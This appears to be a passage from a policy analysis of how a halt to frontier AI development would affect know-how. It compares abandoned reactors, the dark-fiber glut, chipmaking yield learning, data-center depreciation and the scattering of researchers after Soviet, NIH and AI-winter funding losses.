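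The abandoned reactors at V.C. Summer will be a harder test, because they need large construction crews as well as repairs. In 2025 Santee Cooper, the state-owned utility that holds the site, chose Brookfield to explore finishing them. Brookfield is an investment company that owns part of Westinghouse. A state advisory council had visited in 2024 and found the structures and stored equipment in good condition. A builder could use the corrected drawings from Vogtle but would need new licenses, since the original owners gave theirs up. The plan began with a feasibility period of up to two years, so it does not yet have a reliable cost estimate.

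### The fiber glut

Fiber-optic cable was in far greater surplus than reactors ever were. Between 1996 and 2001, American telecom companies laid more than 80 million miles of fiber, by a common estimate that counts each strand in a cable separately. They had been told that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, showed that it was doubling about once a year. Estimates from the time suggest that companies were using less than 5% of the fiber. The unused strands are called dark fiber because no light passes through them.

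Too many companies had built networks on the same routes, and prices collapsed. 360networks went bankrupt in 2001, followed in 2002 by Global Crossing, Williams Communications, Metromedia Fiber Network, XO and WorldCom, which had falsified its accounts. Global Crossing had listed about $22 billion in assets. In 2003 a Singapore company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. That price valued all its shares at about $400 million, less than 2% of the listed assets.

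The cables stayed in the ground and came back into use under new owners. Google was buying dark fiber by 2005 to connect its data centers. Level 3, a network company that had survived the crash, bought Global Crossing in 2011 for about $1.9 billion in shares, plus its debts. Metromedia's network, renamed AboveNet, sold for $2.2 billion in 2012. Later internet companies got a national network without paying its full cost because the original investors had lost most of their money building it.

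### Why the cable kept its value

Glass fiber lasts for decades without a maintenance crew if water and digging machines don't reach it. Most of the cost of an underground route comes from digging the trench and getting permission to cross other people's land. Adding strands to a cable costs little by comparison, so companies deliberately buried some of the spare fiber that looked like waste.

The equipment at each end can also improve without anyone touching the cable. It sends several colors of light through one strand, each carrying its own stream of data, so a strand's capacity is:

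number of colors × data rate of each color

A good system in 2000 might have carried 80 colors of light at 10 gigabits a second each, for a total of 800 gigabits a second. A modern one with 64 colors at 400 gigabits a second each can carry 25,600, or 32 times as much, although old fiber can't always reach the highest rates over long distances. Without such improvements, traffic that doubled every year would have taken a little over four years to fill a network that started 5% full.

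Fiber is therefore an unusually favorable case, because the expensive part barely aged and the part that became obsolete was relatively cheap to replace. Reactors are a less favorable case, because their steam generators corrode and their operators need constant training. The chips in an AI data center lose value much faster than glass fiber.

### What happened to the makers of optical parts

The companies that made lasers and other parts for these networks fared much worse than the cable, because nobody needed new equipment for dark strands. JDS Uniphase, the largest maker of optical components, shrank from nearly 29,000 employees at its peak in early 2001 to around 6,000 within about three years. It and several competitors moved much of their manufacturing to China and other parts of Asia to save money.

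Erica Fuchs of Carnegie Mellon University has studied what this did to integrated photonics, which combines several optical devices on one chip. In *Design for Location?* (2010), she and Randolph Kirchain used data from manufacturers to model the cost of two designs. One put a laser and a modulator, which encodes data onto the light, on a single chip. The other, older design used a laser and modulator made separately and then assembled.

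They found that the integrated design was cheaper than the older one if a company made both in the United States. But making the older design in developing East Asia was cheaper still, and companies could not yet make the integrated chip there. Suppose the older design's separate parts cost $100 to make in America and $70 in Asia, while the integrated chip costs $85 in America. A company that stays in America has good reason to develop the chip, but one that can move abroad has more reason to keep making the older design, even if integration would eventually lead to better products.

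The chip's production was difficult to move because engineers did not understand the process well enough to write complete instructions. They had to work close to the production line, adjust it and see what happened. A company that moved its factory could therefore lose this tacit knowledge even while it continued to sell lasers.

Many of the companies developing integration gave it up, but some of the skill survived at other companies in the United States. Fuchs, Chia-Hsuan Yang and Rebecca Nugent tracked patents and inventors in *Gains from Others' Losses* (2016). After companies moved production abroad, they produced fewer patents in integration, but some of their inventors went to companies that had kept manufacturing in the United States and continued the work there. Infinera, an American company founded during the boom, made integrated chips in its own California factory.

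Lower wages would probably have drawn some factories to Asia even without the crash, but the crash made saving money urgent and removed the demand that might have paid for a new design. When demand for optical parts returned, buyers could get conventional lasers from Asia, so the networks could expand without American manufacturing recovering. The US government still thought the domestic capability was worth rebuilding, and in 2015 it committed $110 million to AIM Photonics, a research institute meant to help American companies make integrated optical chips.

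## What a pause would do to chipmaking and data centers

Advanced chip factories depend on the same kind of hands-on knowledge that tied integrated photonics to its production lines. Making a leading-edge processor takes hundreds of steps, in which machines deposit, pattern and etch one thin layer after another on a silicon wafer, so an engineer who adjusts an early step may wait weeks to find out whether the change helped.

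### Where the know-how lies

Each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, starts out with many defects. Engineers trace them to a machine, a chemical or a setting and correct them, which raises the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple formula relates yield to the chip's area, A, and the average number of fatal defects per square centimeter, D:

yield = e^(−A × D)

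If a new node has 0.5 defects per square centimeter, about 61% of phone chips with an area of 1 square centimeter will work, but only 2% of AI chips eight times as large. If engineers cut the defect density to 0.1, the yields rise to 90% and 45%. Designers can rescue some large chips by switching off a faulty section, but small chips are still better to practice on. Phone makers have often been a new node's first customers, so phone orders alone could pay for much of the yield learning that AI chips need.

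Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that yields improve through deliberate work to raise them, not just through making more chips. They also found that some knowledge is specific to the site where engineers developed a process, so a company loses it when it moves the process elsewhere. Intel long dealt with this by copying its development factory in every detail, in case something that seemed unimportant turned out to matter, as the impurity in Fogbank did.

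Toolmakers hold another part of the know-how. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and its engineers work inside customers' factories to keep the machines running. These engineers could move to another chipmaker if one stopped, but they would have nothing to practice on if all of them did.

Chipmakers also work on several generations of manufacturing process at once. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips for other firms, began mass production at 2 nm in late 2025 while still expanding at 3 nm and developing two later processes. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive said customers now start working with the company at least two to three years ahead. A long halt could therefore delay processes that are years from production.

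### What carries over from one generation to the next

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) contains the best-known measurements of learning in chipmaking. It covers DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, using quarterly shipments by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992. As many as 90% of chips could be faulty early in a generation, but with practice that could fall below 10%. Costs fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, against the 6% that planners use for reactors. Chip output also doubles much more often than reactor output, so chipmakers' costs fall faster.

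A company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. Its experience was roughly:

E = Q + 0.3 × (W − Q)

Here Q is the company's own cumulative output and W is the world's. Suppose the world has made 10 million chips. A company that made 2 million of them has the equivalent of 4.4 million chips of experience, while one that made none has 3 million. At a 20% learning rate, the newcomer's costs would be only about 13% higher. This probably understates a newcomer's costs, because every company in the data was already producing. Still, it suggests that one company or country could pause at a modest cost and then learn from those that continued, which would not be possible after a worldwide pause.

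Experience making one generation of DRAM memory chips helped companies little with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a sizable benefit in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven inexperienced companies successfully entered the market and five left. A DRAM generation lasted only three to five years, so if companies largely start over with each one, much of the know-how lost in a pause would have become obsolete anyway.

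That conclusion needs some caution, partly because Irwin and Klenow had no cost data and inferred costs from prices and market shares. In one of the five cases without a clear benefit, the estimated carry-over was large but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found pervasive learning across generations of another kind of memory chip. Both studies measured whether making an old chip lowers the cost of a new one, which is different from the ability to develop a new process. A company that broke up its research team could lose that ability even if its factory experience was about to lose its value anyway.

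### Chipmakers that stopped or fell behind

GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, gave up its 7 nm process in August 2018, shortly before it planned to start production, because it had too few customers to justify the expense. The company cut about 5% of its workforce and moved many of its leading engineers to older processes, and AMD took its 7 nm orders to TSMC. GlobalFoundries later made a profit on chips for cars, phones and other products that don't need the newest nodes, but it has not returned to the leading edge. Its history shows that making older chips isn't enough to keep a company at the leading edge, but it can't show how hard a return would be, since GlobalFoundries never tried.

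Intel fell behind even though it never stopped making chips. It planned to introduce its 10 nm process in 2016 but did not ship the chips in large numbers until 2019, mainly because it had tried to shrink the circuitry too much in one step with older lithography machines. Its next process was also late. In late 2025 Intel began making chips on 18A, which competes with TSMC's 2 nm process. The recovery took most of a decade, although Intel had customers, experienced engineers and working factories throughout. A company coming back from a complete halt would have none of these at first. Intel's progress also still depends on demand. In July 2025 it warned investors that it might stop developing its next process, 14A, without a major outside customer.

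Japan is attempting something closer to a restart. Its companies stopped developing new processes for logic chips, which do the computing, at around 40 nm. In 2022, more than a decade later, a group of Japanese companies founded Rapidus to make 2 nm chips with government support. Rapidus got the basic technology from IBM and sent about 150 engineers to New York State to learn it. It started a pilot line in Hokkaido in April 2025 and announced working test transistors that July. By then the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion.

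That was fast, but Rapidus doesn't plan to start mass production until 2027, so it has yet to show that it can make 2 nm chips in volume with good yields. It also had help that a worldwide halt would remove. IBM had kept doing research, ASML had kept building machines, and Japanese makers of chip materials and equipment had stayed among the best in the world.

### AI's share of revenue and of factory output

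AI chips make up a much larger share of the chip industry's revenue than of its output. In its *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* (2026), Deloitte expected AI chips to bring in about $500 billion in 2026, roughly half of all chip sales, from fewer than 20 million chips. The industry sold about a trillion chips of all kinds in 2025. Revenue determines how much companies can invest, but AI's share of wafers is a better guide to who would still have work during a pause.

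The two estimates of that share below are only roughly comparable. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, looked only at TSMC's 3 nm lines. The two also differ on what counts as AI.

| What AI takes up | Share | Period | Source |
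|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's revenue (accelerators only) | High teens | 2025 | TSMC |
| World output of 3–5 nm wafers | About 12% | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| TSMC's 3 nm wafers | Just under 60% | 2026 | The Decoder |
| TSMC's 3 nm wafers | 86% (forecast) | 2027 | The Decoder |
| Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory | Over 90% | 2025 | Epoch AI |

An accelerator is a chip specialized for AI calculations. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside the accelerator, and the packaging in the table, which TSMC calls CoWoS, connects the two. The share of 3 nm wafers is rising quickly because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are moving their main accelerators to that node at about the same time.

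TSMC's quarterly breakdown doesn't include a newer figure for accelerators. It reports a broader category, high-performance computing, which supplied 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. That share overstates AI's part of revenue, because the category also includes chips for ordinary PCs and game consoles (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC posts record quarter results*). The accelerator figure leaves out the other processors and networking chips that AI data centers need, so it is too low.

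Nvidia depends on AI far more than TSMC does, with more than nine-tenths of its 2026 revenue coming from data centers. Memory makers are in between. At SK Hynix, the leading maker of HBM, HBM already made up more than 40% of DRAM revenue in late 2024. AI also raises these companies' earnings on ordinary memory, because shifting capacity to HBM leaves less for other products. Deloitte reports that prices for consumer memory roughly quadrupled between September and November 2025.

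### Whether advanced chipmaking needs AI

Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues in *AI helped save the chip industry* (2025) that without AI, advanced chipmaking would become unsustainable unless the industry found another reason for people to invest. He writes that each new process costs more and improves chips less, and that few customers outside AI want to pay for it. He was writing in July 2025, when he thought AI progress might be stalling. It has not stalled since, but his argument about costs doesn't depend on a stall.

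TSMC's accounts partly support this. The company says 2 nm capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of 3 nm capacity, and that capacity for the later A14 process will cost even more. In the five years to 2025, it spent $167 billion on factories and equipment and $30 billion on research.

Even so, TSMC would be a very large company without AI. It had revenue of $122 billion in 2025 and expects 44% growth in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). That growth would bring revenue to about $176 billion. If accelerators make up a fifth of that, losing them all would leave about $140 billion, more than in 2025. Losing the whole high-performance computing category would leave about $56 billion, roughly its revenue in 2021, when TSMC was already selling 5 nm chips and developing smaller ones.

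TSMC has already been through a milder slump. In 2023 its revenue fell by about 9% in dollars and it cut capital spending, but 2 nm production still began on schedule in 2025. Without AI, new nodes would probably arrive more slowly because fewer customers would share their higher cost, but demand from phones and PCs could keep existing nodes running. The fund manager VanEck also argues in *What If AI Went Away Today?* that other markets would sustain demand, though it has an interest in saying so.

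Deloitte concludes that a fall in AI demand would have little effect on chip factories or the companies that equip them, because AI chips take up so little manufacturing capacity. This was reasonable when AI used 12% of advanced wafers, but it is much less convincing for a 3 nm line where AI takes up 60% or 86% of capacity. Phone makers could take back some of that capacity, since TSMC is now moving it from phones to AI, but they could hardly take all of it at once.

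The conclusion is also too optimistic about toolmakers, whose orders depend on how fast capacity is growing:

machine orders = replacement + expansion

Suppose a chipmaker replaces 5% of its machines each year and expands by 20%. If it stops expanding, its machine orders fall by 80%. TSMC has about 25 new factories planned or under construction, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *TSMC (Q3 Results)*, and plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026. A pause that held AI demand level could therefore badly hurt the companies that make these machines, even while the chip factories stayed busy.

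### Three kinds of pause

Developers' pauses in 2026 were too short to show how chipmaking would respond, so what follows is inferred from these figures and some assumed ones. TSMC reported record profits for the quarter in which OpenAI paused, but a longer slowdown could have a different effect. A market analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) said chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if AI companies slowed their work on new models.

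A cap on the largest training runs would probably barely affect chipmaking. If those runs use a tenth of all AI computing and every other use doubles each year, other uses would absorb the freed chips in about two months. Chip orders might grow more slowly for a while, but factories, packaging lines and memory makers would keep their staff. The main loss would be practice in running very large training jobs.

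If governments halted frontier research but let existing services continue, far more chips would become available. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which $5 billion went to research and training and $2 billion to running models for users. If the same split applied across the industry, services would initially need only two-sevenths of the existing chips. User demand would fill the rest in 1.8 years if it doubled every year, or in 3.7 years if it grew by 40% a year. Until then, AI companies would need few new chips.

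The actual drop would probably be smaller, because use of AI services has grown greatly since 2024. But packaging and HBM have few customers outside AI, so they would shrink most. TSMC could turn some 3 nm lines back to phone chips, and cheaper memory might revive phone sales. Designers would still have reason to make chips that run existing models at lower cost, so their teams might shrink without breaking up. New process nodes would come later, and some of the people developing them might leave.

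A halt to AI chips would do the most damage to chipmaking skills. Existing services would run on a slowly shrinking stock of accelerators, while factories kept making phone and PC chips. More than 90% of the demand for CoWoS packaging and HBM would disappear. Memory makers could switch the wafers back to ordinary DRAM, but HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity for the same amount of memory, so the market would suddenly have far too much DRAM. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School told Fortune (2026) that the AI memory boom resembles earlier memory cycles, only bigger. Past slumps have put memory makers out of business, including Germany's Qimonda in 2009.

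Know-how in stacking memory and joining it to large processors would be the most likely to fade, though some packaging engineers could move to phone and PC processors, which use related methods. The skill is fairly new on this scale. By Epoch AI's figures, TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its process for joining memory to processors, grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. That suggests a working team can expand very quickly, but a disbanded one would have to relearn the process first. A ban on all advanced chips, including those for phones, would be much worse, because it would also stop the yield learning and equipment maintenance that phone orders pay for.

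Chip supply might recover slowly after a pause even if nobody had forgotten anything. SemiAnalysis notes that the AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. SemiAnalysis expects the resulting shortage to last at least two more years, since TSMC has to build and equip new cleanrooms.

### Buildings that last and chips that don't

A data center combines parts with very different lifetimes. In its accounts, Amazon spreads the cost of buildings over up to 40 years, but in 2025 it cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast. Meta extended the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years that same year.

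Assumptions about how long AI chips last affect their owners' reported profits. A $30,000 accelerator costs $10,000 a year if its owner writes it off over three years, and $5,000 a year over six. According to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, the investor Michael Burry and the researcher Mihir Kshirsagar think AI chips last two or three years. Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six years, citing evidence from actual use, but it benefits when customers believe its chips will last.

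Physical wear doesn't justify the shorter estimate. AFP cites an annual failure rate of 9% from Meta's work on its Llama model. Meta's account of training Llama 3 lists 220 faults in graphics chips or their memory over 54 days on 16,384 chips, which works out to about the same rate. If every fault destroyed a chip, 75% of the chips would still work after three years and 57% after six. The true losses are probably lower, since some of the faults were surely repairable.

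The stronger argument for a short life is that better chips make old ones uneconomic. An owner should keep using an old chip as long as:

running cost of old chip < purchase cost + running cost of new chip

with all the costs measured per unit of computing. If electricity is scarce, the owner also has to count the more valuable work that a new chip could do with the same power. Data centers often face that problem now, which helps explain why some owners might replace chips that still work.

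How much a pause would change this calculation depends on what it stops. Under a cap on training runs, new chips would keep arriving and old ones would lose value about as fast as they do today. Under a halt to AI chip production, owners would have nothing better to buy, so an accelerator would stay useful until it broke. At an annual failure rate of 9%, 62% of the stock would remain after five years. The dispute over depreciation therefore has no single answer for every pause, because a chip's useful life depends partly on whether better chips are available.

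Suppose accelerators and other short-lived equipment make up 60% of a data center's cost and last five years, while the buildings and power systems make up the rest and last 25. After T years, up to five, the remaining value as a share of the original cost is:

0.6 × (1 − T / 5) + 0.4 × (1 − T / 25)

This gives 73% after two years and 32% after five. Most of that loss would have happened without a pause, but the owner would have had years of work from the chips. If the center stood idle, its owner would have to buy new accelerators before earning back the cost of the old ones. A center that switched from training to serving users would avoid much of that waste.

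The buildings are more like the fiber cable that outlasted the telecom crash, though they may need refitting. Newer AI systems draw much more power per rack and often need liquid cooling, which many older halls lack. The grid connection may be the most valuable part to keep, since a new one can take years to get, but keeping it can be expensive. Under rules that Ohio regulators approved in 2025, new large data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. That gives owners good reason to use the site for other work, or to sell it to someone who will.

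## Whether researchers scatter when funding or work stops

When a data center sits idle, some of the researchers who used it give up research, some take the same work to another country, and some stay and study something closely related.

A researcher who moves to a neighboring topic keeps most of the old skill in practice and can switch back within months if the money returns. A researcher who emigrates also keeps the skill, so the world loses little, but the home country has to win that person back from a new employer. Leaving research is the hardest to reverse, because unused skills fade while the field advances. KFF Health News interviewed a scientist who had quit the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and was considering working in real estate full time, for better pay and less stress.

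### Soviet scientists after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union almost ended public funding for one of the world's two largest scientific workforces. Some scientists earned as little as $7 a month. Many leading scientists took top positions abroad, and thousands of others left science (Dezhina and Graham, 2002). Close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States in the 1990s (Ganguli, 2014, *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge*). *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, Ganguli's study of more than 15,000 scientists, found that the emigrants were younger and more productive than those who stayed, so a headcount understates what Russia lost.

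In 1993 the financier George Soros paid for emergency grants of $500, about a year's salary, to more than 26,000 Soviet scientists. Applicants needed at least three papers in listed journals since 1988. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, used this rule to measure what the money did. She compared scientists whose earliest relevant paper came out in 1988, just in time to count, with similar scientists whose paper came out in 1987. Some eligible scientists never applied and the records were imperfect, so just making the cutoff raised the chance of a grant by only 15 percentage points. To find the effect of the grant itself, she had to scale up the difference between the two groups:

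effect of grant = jump in outcome at the cutoff / jump in share receiving the grant

Scientists just past the cutoff published about 0.4 more papers in 1994–97, which by this method implies that the grant itself added more than two and a half papers. A fuller calculation found that it added 1.9 papers to the 1.7 published by scientists just short of the cutoff. The grant also raised the share still in science in 1998–2002 by 40 percentage points, from 50%.

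The 40-point estimate is rough because dividing by 0.15 magnifies chance differences almost sevenfold. Ganguli also used publication to judge who was still in science, so she counted emigrants who published and would have missed people who kept working without publishing. But the journal version of the study, *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), also found that the grants, which cost only about $14 million in total, kept scientists in research and had long-lasting effects.

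The effects depended on a scientist's other options. Outside Moscow, the grant kept many people in science. In Moscow, which had better jobs outside science and more sources of funding, it had no such effect, but it reduced emigration by 32 percentage points among those who kept publishing. Larger grants for top scientists' teams made the leaders 5.7 points more likely to emigrate, perhaps because they had stayed productive enough for foreign universities to want them. Junior colleagues who had probably shared the money were more likely to stay in science until 1997, but not afterward.

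### Late and canceled American grants

A laboratory can lose staff after even a short gap in funding. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) linked university payments to tax and earnings records. They compared workers in laboratories whose NIH money arrived more than 30 days late with workers in laboratories without such a delay, both before and after it. In laboratories that relied on a single major NIH grant, the delay raised a worker's chance of later having no job in the United States by 3 percentage points, a 40% increase. About half of these people seem to have left the country permanently.

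A delay would therefore push about 30 of every 1,000 people out of American jobs, 15 of them permanently abroad. That loss is small, but the funding was only delayed rather than cut off. The losses fell on trainees, such as graduate students and postdoctoral researchers (postdocs), while faculty were largely unaffected. So were people in laboratories with several grants, so a second source of money evidently protects a team well.

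The US government made much deeper cuts in 2025. It terminated 2,291 NIH grants worth about $2.5 billion and froze another 1,534 between February and August, according to CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts*. These figures come from a study by Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (2026), which describes who lost grants but cannot show what the losses caused. In a survey of nearly 1,000 grantees covered in Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026), 35% had recovered all their funding, 26% some and 27% none.

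No national count exists of the scientists who left (Los Angeles Times, *Meet the researchers leaving the U.S. over Trump's funding cuts*, 2026), so most of the evidence comes from surveys. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (*Before the Exodus?*, 2026) asked 916 young biomedical scientists about their plans shortly after the changes began. Barely half expected to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from what they recalled expecting six months earlier, and the share likely to stay in the country fell by 21 points. These drops may be exaggerated if upset respondents remembered being more content than they were, and plans often change.

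Far fewer researchers seem to leave than consider leaving. In an early 2025 poll by the journal Nature, 75% of more than 1,200 researchers said they were thinking of leaving the country, but Hindustan Times' *America is on the precipice of an academic brain drain* noted that few had yet gone and that unhappy researchers were probably more likely to respond. A year later, 13% of NIH researchers in another survey said their laboratories had lost people to other countries (Ostertag 2026, *Fact of the Week*). If most of these laboratories lost only one or two people, the share of scientists who left must be lower still.

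More than one in six respondents to a survey of NIH grantees in Massachusetts had lost researchers to other countries, and a third had laid off staff (Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia*). But only about 370 of nearly 4,000 scientists replied (MassINC Polling Group's *MPG partners with The Boston Globe to survey NIH grantees in Massachusetts*). If everyone who had lost a researcher to another country replied, the share among all nearly 4,000 could be below 2%.

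Government employment data are firmer. Scientific American reported that by early 2026, more than 10,000 people with doctorates in science and related fields had lost or left their jobs because of federal workforce cuts. That figure includes people who retired or found similar work elsewhere, so it doesn't measure how much expertise was lost.

Restoring funding does not bring back a team that has broken up. Sean Eddy, a computational biologist at Harvard, said in Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) that losing his funding had set his laboratory back a decade. At 60, he thought this was "probably not recoverable". He hoped a younger scientist would take over the empty laboratory, but Harvard had frozen hiring.

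Major research universities also admitted 15% fewer doctoral students in fall 2026 than a year earlier, according to UA.News' *Scientists are leaving the US over uncertainty about federal funding*. That class should finish around 2031 or 2032, so there will be fewer new scientists then even if funding recovers next year.

### The AI winters

AI research has had two long slumps, known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and British support shrank to a few universities. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, cut back open-ended AI research and ended a speech recognition program at Carnegie Mellon University worth about $3 million a year. The second slump began in the late 1980s. The market for specialized AI computers collapsed, many companies selling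 expert systems (programs built from specialists' rules) failed or shrank, and DARPA made further cuts.

During the AI winters, funders lost interest, but nobody banned the work. Many researchers stayed in computing and called their work robotics, pattern recognition or machine learning. Others emigrated. Geoffrey Hinton, who had studied neural networks in Edinburgh, had trouble finding support in Britain and moved to the United States, then to Toronto in 1987. There is no reliable count of how many people left the field, so the rate of loss is unknown.

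Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units, went out of fashion again in the 1990s. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research had supported Hinton's move to Toronto, and in 2004 it began funding a small program he led. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who had also kept working on neural networks, joined it. The modest funding paid for regular meetings and helped the group attract students to an unpopular subject.

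In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won an image recognition contest. Their network's five best guesses left out the right label for 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up's. They had trained it on 1.2 million labeled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. Other researchers had collected the photographs, and gamers had paid for the progress in graphics cards.

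This type of network dated from the 1980s, so its revival needed more than a surviving group of believers. Hinton later gave four reasons for the earlier disappointments. Researchers had too little data, their computers were too slow, they set a network's starting values badly, and they chose the wrong function for its units to compute. More data and faster chips therefore probably determined when the revival came, while experienced researchers found the corrections to method that let them use both.

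The revival did not depend on one team. A Swiss group had already won image contests in 2011 with neural networks trained on graphics cards, though it too had worked on neural networks through the lean years. If everyone had given up, newcomers could still have read the old papers but would have had to rediscover the practical tricks. That seems more likely to have caused a delay of a few years than a permanent loss.

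### Pauses that scientists expected to end

In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, mainly those that might spread antibiotic resistance or genes from tumor viruses. Scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed the following February that most of the work could resume with precautions. The pause lasted about seven months, and laboratories carried on with their other research. Researchers do not appear to have left the field in large numbers, and by 1976 investors were backing Genentech, one of the first companies founded on the technique.

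The US government's pause on gain-of-function funding was longer, from October 2014 to December 2017, and had no fixed end date. It covered experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but NIH later exempted about half. Laboratories could still study the same viruses in other ways. The leading groups survived, and the government later approved new influenza experiments by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, whose earlier work had started the controversy. Their return shows that senior scientists stayed, but it is little evidence of whether postdocs and technicians did, and they are the most likely to leave during a gap.

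A researcher's decision to wait depends on how long the pause seems likely to last. Someone with no work will tend to leave if:

w × L > M

Here w is the monthly cost of waiting in lost pay and progress, L is the number of months the person expects to wait, and M is the cost of changing jobs. If waiting costs $4,000 a month and moving costs $40,000, the researcher will wait out a pause expected to last up to ten months. If the government announces a two-year halt, the same person has reason to leave on the first day. Many departures could therefore happen at the start, unlike the steady loss in the small model of a stall.

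Promised end dates help only as long as people believe them. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to their most controversial experiments, but the halt lasted a year.

### AI know-how in people, files and models

AI researchers could stay close to their old work more easily than reactor builders could. Under a cap on the largest training runs, they could experiment with smaller models, which calls for many of the same skills. Even a halt to all capability research would leave jobs in safety, security and running existing models. After the last nuclear site closes, its welders can find other welding jobs, but that work gives them no practice in meeting nuclear standards.

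AI developers also store much of their know-how in forms that are easy to copy, including papers, code, training records and trained models. Code is a better record than an engineering drawing because a newcomer can run it and check whether the result matches the old one. If a detail matters for reasons nobody understood, as with the impurity in Fogbank, engineers can often find it by changing one thing at a time in small training runs.

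Files still leave out a lot of know-how. A trained model doesn't show how to repeat the training that produced it. Employees remember which ideas failed and what to do when a run on tens of thousands of chips goes wrong, and only a few companies have people with that experience. Leading developers also publish less about their best methods than they once did, and if one closed, outsiders might never see its records. Old code stops working as chips and software change, although a competent engineer can usually repair it.

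AI systems now do part of the research too. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its software. In September it said Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the second. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", also in September, but people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

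These figures come from fully staffed companies, so they don't show how well a model could help a team that had lost its experts. A stored model could not supply knowledge that the old staff never wrote down, but it could explain old code to new employees and help them repair it, which no archive of drawings could do for Rocketdyne.

### How length and scope would change the loss

Together, these cases suggest the following outcomes for AI researchers. They are judgments, since no government has halted AI research.

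| What stops | After a few months | After several years |
|---|---|---|
| The largest training runs | Almost everyone stays | Most stay nearby, but practice at full scale fades |
| All capability research in one country | Some trainees leave | Many of the best researchers work abroad |
| All capability research worldwide | Most wait if someone pays them | Many change fields and fewer students enter |

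Emigration would preserve know-how but undermine a national pause, because the researchers would continue the same work abroad. Under a worldwide halt they couldn't, so more of them would have to change subjects. Methods would probably still fade more slowly than in construction, because so much is recorded and related work is plentiful. The workforce might not recover any faster than construction's, since training a new researcher takes years. Heninger expects talent to return more slowly than capital after a ban, and the American evidence on trainees gives some support to this view.

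Employers could prevent much of the loss by continuing to pay people, as Anthropic did during its 2026 delay. Suppose 5,000 researchers do the most advanced work and earn $500,000 each. Paying them for a year would cost $2.5 billion, half of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone spent on computing for research and training in 2024. Companies still selling existing models could probably afford that for a year or two, but their investors might not agree to a ten-year halt. The researchers might also leave anyway if they no longer expected to return to their old work.
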